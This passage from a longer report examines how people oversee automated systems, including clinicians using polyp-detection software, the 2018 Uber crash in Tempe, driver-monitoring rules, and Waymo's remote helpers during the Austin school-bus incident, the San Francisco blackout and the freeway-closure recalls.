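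False alarms can also lead people to reject good advice. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about software that marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) during a colonoscopy. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, mostly brief ones caused by folds in the bowel wall or by bowel contents. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while mid-career doctors learned to ignore the false ones. Most late-career doctors stopped using the software because they found it distracting and thought it rarely showed them anything new. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common each response is, but they show how the same product can lead one doctor to trust it too much and another too little.

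### Endoscopists without their software

Polyp software also provides the best-known evidence on deskilling. Endoscopists look for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. It fell at all four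 clinics, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The timing makes the cause uncertain. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients with symptoms from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after, including those with AI. The two groups of patients may therefore have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

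Colonoscopies with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors whose performance AI had already made worse. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates without any loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, although these are too rare for a precise comparison.

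Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
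| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed detectably better or worse after losing the software than before getting it, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a lasting decline as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The inexperienced doctors' results are less certain because some of them performed few colonoscopies in the last phase.

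Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, counts against this explanation. Its doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period, but the study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in detection without AI. However, the doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, adds that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

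*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the study's researchers matched patients statistically instead of assigning them at random, so more patients with cancer may have gone to rooms without AI.

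Together, these studies do not establish that polyp-detection software causes a lasting loss of skill in doctors. A trial could settle the question by randomly choosing which doctors receive the software and then testing all of them without it.

### How supervision failed in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

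| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changed the classification repeatedly, between vehicle, bicycle and other objects |
| 1.2 | It identified a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, the car began to slow down and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer left, at 39 mph |

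Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Meanwhile, Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, near the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

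Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. During that second, the operator was supposed to deal with any real emergency. But the car did not sound an alarm until the delay was over, so the plan worked only if the operator had already noticed the danger. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the experimental system was driving. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to notice that the operator was looking away.

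The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes about human factors in accidents, objects to that ranking. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips along the test route. Using a phone is more of a choice than letting one's mind wander, so Green's argument does not fully explain what Vasquez did. Still, Uber's plan required every operator to resist boredom on every trip, and a camera in the car could have shown the company whether they did.

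### Checking that drivers watch the road

Driver assistance requires the same kind of supervision from customers, who aren't trained or paid to do it. Manufacturers therefore build in driver monitoring, such as a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel or a camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. Both measure only proxies for attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or face the road while thinking about something else.

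Two US agencies deal with the problem. The NTSB investigates crashes but can only make recommendations, as AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* explains. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can set standards and order recalls.

Tesla's Autopilot originally monitored drivers' attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. After a driver died in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the NTSB concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and that force on the wheel was a poor measure of attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks. In April 2024 NHTSA said that misuse of Autopilot had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal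 crashes. It also opened an investigation into whether the recall had gone far enough, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways, and a camera checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away, according to CNN (2026). The Philadelphia driver was drunk and using a phone.

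In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. The monitoring system had failed to detect glances away from the road. Reuters journalist Shepardson reports that the agency also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise at excessive speeds and switch off automatic emergency braking while using it. Ford noted that one driver was impaired by alcohol and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. But alcohol cannot explain the monitoring failure, because such a system needs to detect impaired and distracted drivers.

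The NTSB asked for federal performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction, and changes to BlueCruise. In a 2026 letter to the Secretary of Transportation, it called federal oversight of these systems insufficient and pointed out that no federal rule requires them to record crash data. Without such data, investigators may not know whether the automation was on or when the driver last looked up. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and was already conducting three investigations into BlueCruise.

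US regulators have mostly acted after crashes, through investigations and a recall, while manufacturers have decided for themselves how closely to monitor drivers. A common standard could set a minimum requirement for detecting inattention, but it would also have to limit false warnings. Drivers who often get warnings while watching the road may start to ignore them, as nurses do with sepsis alerts.

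### What doctors and drivers need from a check

The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while the car in Tempe hit Herzberg less than six seconds after its software first detected her. A doctor who doubts the system's advice can order another test or ask a colleague. At 70 mph, a driver who looks away for five seconds travels more than 150 metres. Longer explanations or second opinions may therefore help a doctor, but a driver needs to be watching before anything goes wrong.

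Drivers usually find out at once if they fail to correct a dangerous error. But most trips end safely whether or not the driver was paying attention, so drivers come to believe that looking away is harmless. Doctors often get no feedback. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may go to another hospital, and a cancer that both endoscopist and software missed may take years to appear. Hospitals can partly make up for this by reviewing later diagnoses and telling doctors which advice they were wrong to accept or reject.

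People checking a system can miss its errors when they have too much or too little to do. Doctors and nurses may have too many alerts to answer, while a driver on an empty highway has little to do, and more reliable automation makes the job even duller. Cameras and warnings can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but they don't make hours of watching easier. Driverless taxis avoid this problem because nobody has to watch each trip, though some still depend on remote assistants.

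## Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless taxi operators employ remote helpers for when a car's software cannot work out what to do. Much of the public evidence about these helpers concerns Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### How a car gets help

In Waymo's system, the car's software contacts the remote helper first. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. If the software cannot determine which lane the cones close, it may send that question to a helper. The helper can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Sometimes the helper only needs to mark a lane as closed. In harder cases, the helper can propose a path or request that the car use a particular lane.

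The software checks the helper's reply against its other information and may reject it. It also keeps looking for a solution while it waits, so if a lorry blocking the street drives away, the car can leave before anyone answers. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of these situations without help. If a car remains stuck, a roadside crew can drive it away.

For some questions, however, the car waits for an answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) said that a car may ask a helper to confirm that it can cross a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. The car then stays where it is until a helper responds.

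### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the answers in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the seven companies would say how often its helpers intervene. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how many helpers a fleet needs or how many wrong answers might reach cars on the road.

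Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of its helpers work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. No other company in the inquiry used helpers overseas. Waymo requires its helpers in the Philippines to have a local driving licence but not a US one, and Senator Markey's office objects that the rules of the road differ between countries.

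The companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel between car and helper. A dash means that Markey's office gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, helpers in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, helpers abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to helper, 80 back | – |
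| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. A car at 25 mph travels almost three metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay matters a great deal when someone is steering the car from another continent, but much less when the car has already stopped and a helper needs several seconds to study the scene. Tesla's missing figure is therefore the most troubling, because Tesla told Markey that its helpers can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

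Several companies said that if a car cannot reach a helper in time, it should enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without the help it requested.

### Whether helpers drive the car

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo told its critics that its helpers respond to requests with advice that the software can use or reject, and do not continuously monitor cars. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company also told Markey its staff had never moved a taxi remotely on US roads, although in rare circumstances they could move one that had stopped.

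Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, rejects the distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who supplies even one additional input can count as a driver, whether or not they have a pedal. He suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to Level 4.

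As Waymo says, its helpers do not steer or brake. How much they control in practice depends on whether the software has independent grounds for rejecting their advice. If a helper proposes a path through a parked van, the software can reject it because the car's sensors detect the van. But if the software requests help with something it could not resolve itself, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

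### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, stop signs that swing out from the side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened when a school bus stopped to load students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the helper replied, a fourth human driver passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.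 The helper, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind the Waymo car did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

The software had correctly stopped the car, but the person checking it made a mistake. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two conditions. A "No" could mean that the other vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and a helper in a hurry could answer one part without considering the other.

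Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The helper was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using staff overseas. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds is an unlikely cause, since the car had stood there while four other vehicles passed, but an unusually slow connection remains possible.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Waymo could program its cars to stay stopped whenever their cameras detect an extended stop arm, regardless of a helper's answer. Some cars would then get stuck beside parked buses with broken stop arms, but that seems worth accepting to protect children who are crossing the road.

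### What the school bus recall fixed

A month earlier, Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that it had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the road.

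A driverless car should stop for a school bus that is loading children, and it should also avoid blocking buses. When these rules conflicted, Waymo's software sometimes prioritized the second. Between November 5 and November 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for the bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The recall report does not mention remote assistance. In January, the car on East Oltorf Street stayed stopped until the helper's answer arrived. If that answer set the car moving, the new priority rule would not have prevented the violation.

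The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked the company to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports that Waymo refused.

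On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a pupil was crossing the street.

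NHTSA intends to find out whether the later violations came from helpers' answers, the original fault or something else, so its query does not show that the fix failed. The NTSB is also still investigating, and Koopman expected its final report to take one to two years.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on people who happen to see a car pass a bus.

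Comparisons with human drivers are equally unsettled. Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars handled encounters with school buses better than people do, but Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse.

### The blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote helper first.

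The first outages reached traffic signals at around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble, according to Waymo's filing. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Helpers took longer to respond, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages, but it had not yet adapted them to a fleet of this size.

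*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, but the company later disclosed some figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops in which a car could not proceed for at least two minutes. Some cars stopped more than once, and Waymo says the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

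*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Others obstructed emergency crews. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars already on the road still had to get through the dark junctions or find somewhere to park.

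Soon after the outage, law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected everything the helpers suggested, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account suggests an overload of requests. Failed connections may still have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

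Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for confirmation, so both the software and the staffing caused the queue.

### How a queue of requests builds up

Because Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help, the request rates and handling times below are invented. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and that a helper spends 30 seconds on each. The average number of busy helpers is

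3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25.

With 70 helpers on duty and an average of 25 busy, an average of 45 are free. Requests may be independent, as when one car meets odd cones in Phoenix while another meets a badly parked van in Los Angeles. If they are, the number of busy helpers has a standard deviation of roughly five (the square root of 25), so it will usually stay within about ten of the average, and the chance that 70 cars need help at the same moment is negligible.

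Now suppose the power fails in one city, and 1,000 of the cars begin to send ten requests an hour each. They generate 10,000 requests an hour, and the other 2,000 cars still generate 2,000. Each helper can answer 120 an hour, so 70 helpers can answer 8,400. Requests exceed capacity by 3,600 an hour, or 60 a minute.

The queue cannot keep growing at that speed, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If the rate of ten requests an hour applies only while a car is driving, and helpers answer requests in the order they arrive, the queue levels off with about 450 cars waiting or receiving help. About 100 of those cars are in other cities, where the traffic lights are working but the cars share the same helpers. At that level, each request takes a little over three minutes, including the wait.

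Requests that arrive together can cause delays even when the total number is small. If 840 requests, each taking 30 seconds to answer, arrive evenly over an hour, they keep an average of seven helpers busy, and hardly any car waits. If all 840 arrive at once, the 70 helpers need twelve rounds to answer them, and the last cars wait five and a half minutes before a helper looks at their requests.

During a blackout, many cars request help at once because they face the same problem and run much the same software. These surges are hard to predict from ordinary days, when a manager who saw 45 helpers idle might reasonably conclude that the company employed too many.

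Real queues can also be worse than this one. Smith noticed that some of the stalled taxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Helpers may then need to free a particular car first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. He adds that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone would.

In the hypothetical blackout, the company could keep up by putting 100 helpers on duty. Alternatively, it could change the software so that each affected car asked for help six times an hour instead of ten. That would reduce the total to 8,000 requests, which the existing staff could just handle.

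### Stopping in a traffic lane

A car that stops because it is uncertain can create a hazard, as in the hypothetical case of the fallen branch. Smith argues that what a car does while it waits should affect its official level of automation. He accepts Level 4 for a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for one that pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not.

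The difference matters because a Level 3 system depends on a human who can take over the driving. Nobody in a driverless taxi has that job, and Waymo's helpers only give advice. On Smith's reasoning, a Waymo car that stalls in a lane may need a kind of human backup it does not have.

Smith also wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so that a company could not use the term for a stop in the middle of a junction. Any such standard would have to allow for the circumstances of the stop, since stopping behind a stationary lorry is correct driving, and human drivers also got stuck in San Francisco's gridlock that evening.

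### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests at dark signals. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company described a system for deciding which problems to handle first and more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline.

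Reducing requests deals most directly with the cause of the backlog. But cars will then cross more dark junctions without a human check, which is safe only if the software can judge those junctions well. Waymo says its cars could already do so in most cases. Triage can get the cars causing the worst obstruction moving sooner, but it does not let helpers answer more requests.

The alert should help Waymo act earlier. Koopman told Fortune that the company should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Sam Cooper, a Waymo manager, told the hearing that the company at first let trips in progress continue because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely.

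These changes mainly prepare Waymo for another power cut. An earthquake or flood could cause hundreds of cars to request help with other problems at once, and marking an area as having a blackout would not resolve those requests. SFMTA therefore wants regulators to require companies to make emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in joint exercises with public agencies. Waymo told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. At the hearing, city supervisors asked when the company would increase its capacity to respond, and its representatives declined to say.

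## Driverless cars among emergency crews and road workers

When traffic lights lose power, as they did in San Francisco, drivers can follow the written rule for a four-way stop. But at a fire, a crash or a road repair, the people working there decide who may go where. A police officer may wave cars through a red light or down the wrong side of the road. Firefighters may park an engine across two lanes to shield themselves from traffic, lay a hose across the road and put out flares. Someone may tie tape between two lamp posts. No map shows any of this, and the arrangement can change from minute to minute.

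Human drivers can usually handle emergency scenes and roadworks because they can guess what the crews are trying to do. Few have driven up to a fire hose, but they know that it carries water and that a car on top of it could cut off the supply. A driverless car's software must avoid the hose without that knowledge, or at least stop the car somewhere harmless.

### Seeing a cone and understanding a closure

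A driverless car may fail to detect a traffic cone because of rain or glare. It may also detect every cone and still not treat the lane behind them as closed. The US manual on traffic control devices allows gaps of up to 110 feet, or about seven car lengths, between cones along a closed lane on a 55 mph road. Software that treats cones only as obstacles will detect plenty of room to drive between them, even with better cameras.

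Police officers sometimes close a freeway with a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, perhaps so that a crew can clear debris ahead. Because there are no cones or barriers, every lane still looks open. If a driverless car's software classifies the patrol car as a slow and erratic driver, it may rate overtaking as the safe choice.

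Driverless cars also have to remember hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after one of its cars followed an officer's directions, something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police. If an officer tells a human driver to wait and a lorry then passes between them, the driver keeps waiting because the order still holds. The software has to keep track of the order too, because the car's cameras can't see through the lorry. Waymo finished installing an update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

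### How Waymo lost access to California's freeways

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones lasted most of 2026, despite several attempts to fix it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
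| May 19 | Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installed new software and began to return to freeways |
| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes |
| November 11 | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Waymo explained the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars had not recognised the closure signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to help the cars detect closures. The Bay Area incidents happened less than a month later. Waymo said that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

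A driverless car can perceive everything correctly and still prioritize the wrong hazard. For example, it might detect a fast vehicle close behind, calculate that slowing down is dangerous, and move into the lane beyond the cones, which is empty of traffic but may have road workers standing in it. The 2025 school bus recall involved a similar error of priority.

The May incidents attracted wide attention because a passenger posted a video of a car speeding through cones and past police, as Barmann (2026) recounts in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). On June 17, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,871 cars, all those that could drive on freeways without a driver.

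The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also found better ways to identify planned closures in advance and let remote helpers do more to assist a car that had entered a zone. The company dates its return to freeways to June 25, but passengers seem to have waited longer, as Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart in late July.

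In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass two California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. When an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, it tried to get around him and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Brian Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these events to November 5 and 6, while Barmann places the traffic break early the following week.

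The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any freeway in the state. It found that the repeated incursions posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" and that the corrections made after May had not prevented them. To regain access, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions they are designed for (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

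Waymo responded by also pausing freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume service. Its taxis still provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. Brian Potter reports that the company is also still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

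On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, one for hand signals and one for closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. As of November 30, Waymo's only remedy for the closed lanes was to keep its cars off freeways.

It is unclear how much the June software helped, because none of these accounts gives the cars' freeway mileage. Eleven incidents in the autumn would be an improvement on the spring if the cars had driven many more freeway miles, but the number is still high for a fault that Waymo had declared fixed. The cars missed signs in April and drove between cones in May, so teaching the software to recognize one way of marking a closure may not prepare it for the next. Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances".

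### NHTSA's letter of July 8

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the administrator of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless cars about how the cars behaved around police, firefighters and paramedics. NHTSA (2026) had found a "clear pattern" of interference with these first responders over several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

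Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". A large city has fires and crashes every day, so a car that cannot handle them is unfit for part of its normal work. Engineers therefore have less reason to put off fixing this than they would for a situation their cars will almost never meet. "Functional insufficiency" is also a term in ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, where it covers gaps in a specification as well as limits on performance.

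The letter includes no incident count, company names or comparison with human drivers, who also block ambulances. It therefore shows that the agency considered the problem serious, but not how common it was. Morrison did mention that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail.

He asked developers to turn their resources to the problem immediately, and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. He warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. But the letter set no deadline for a fix and no test that a car had to pass.

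NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced that the agency was developing national performance standards for driverless cars and drafting its first major guidance for their developers since 2017. US law requires such standards to be objective, which will be difficult for emergency and roadwork scenes because people improvise them. A test track can reproduce the same cones and waving officer for every company, but developers could then tune their software to that layout. Varying the layout would make the test more realistic but its results harder to compare.

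Waymo's November recalls came four months after the letter. The hand-signal update directly improved how its cars respond to police, but the traffic break on Interstate 280 suggests that much work remained.

### An empty car at the Dallas explosion

In late May 2026, an empty Waymo car blocked the road as emergency crews rushed to a fatal natural gas explosion at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes police body-camera video showing that a Dallas County deputy constable had to drive the car out of the way.

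The deputy could have shouted at an ordinary driver to move, but the driverless car was empty. Before getting into such a car to move it, an officer has to know that its controls will respond to a person and that it will not set off by itself while they climb in. Otherwise they must phone the company or wait for its staff. Moving the taxi took up some of a deputy's time during a disaster, whether or not the blockage delayed help for anyone in the building.

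In Austin, too, city leaders said that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March, according to a CNN investigation summarized in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). Such delays can kill people without appearing in crash statistics, which don't count a patient who dies because an ambulance arrived late.

Waymo told CNN that the kinds of incidents CNN investigated were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is true, but it is weak evidence of how well the cars behave around emergency crews. Suppose that 500 of 500,000 weekly trips pass an emergency scene, and that the car gets in the way in five of them. (The 500 and the five are invented.) Only 0.001% of all trips would have caused a problem, but one in every hundred driverless cars that firefighters met would have obstructed them. The second figure is more useful to a fire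 department, and calculating it would require a record of the scenes that cars passed without trouble.

### What crews spend on driverless cars

Many calls to the police are less dramatic. San Francisco officials told CNN that officers often have to help with stalled taxis. Waymo's staff also request welfare checks on passengers who do not get out when a ride ends, and responders sometimes find someone drunk and asleep in the back seat. A human taxi driver would usually wake the passenger. Waymo says it has reduced the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half, which suggests that many of those calls were avoidable.

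Training takes time too. A fire department that gives 1,500 firefighters a two-hour session uses 3,000 working hours, and may have to repeat some of the training when a company changes its cars or another company arrives. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (2025), a 20-month study by Trefz, Ivie and colleagues for the Texas Department of Transportation, found gaps in knowledge, operational problems and weaknesses in policy. The team also wrote two guides for crews, one on recognising automated vehicles and the other on dealing with them.

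The researchers also warned readers to check anything they cited, because several operators had entered or left Texas during the study. Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, demonstrated their cars at the researchers' summit in April 2024. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December, so anything crews had learned that applied only to Cruise's cars soon became useless.

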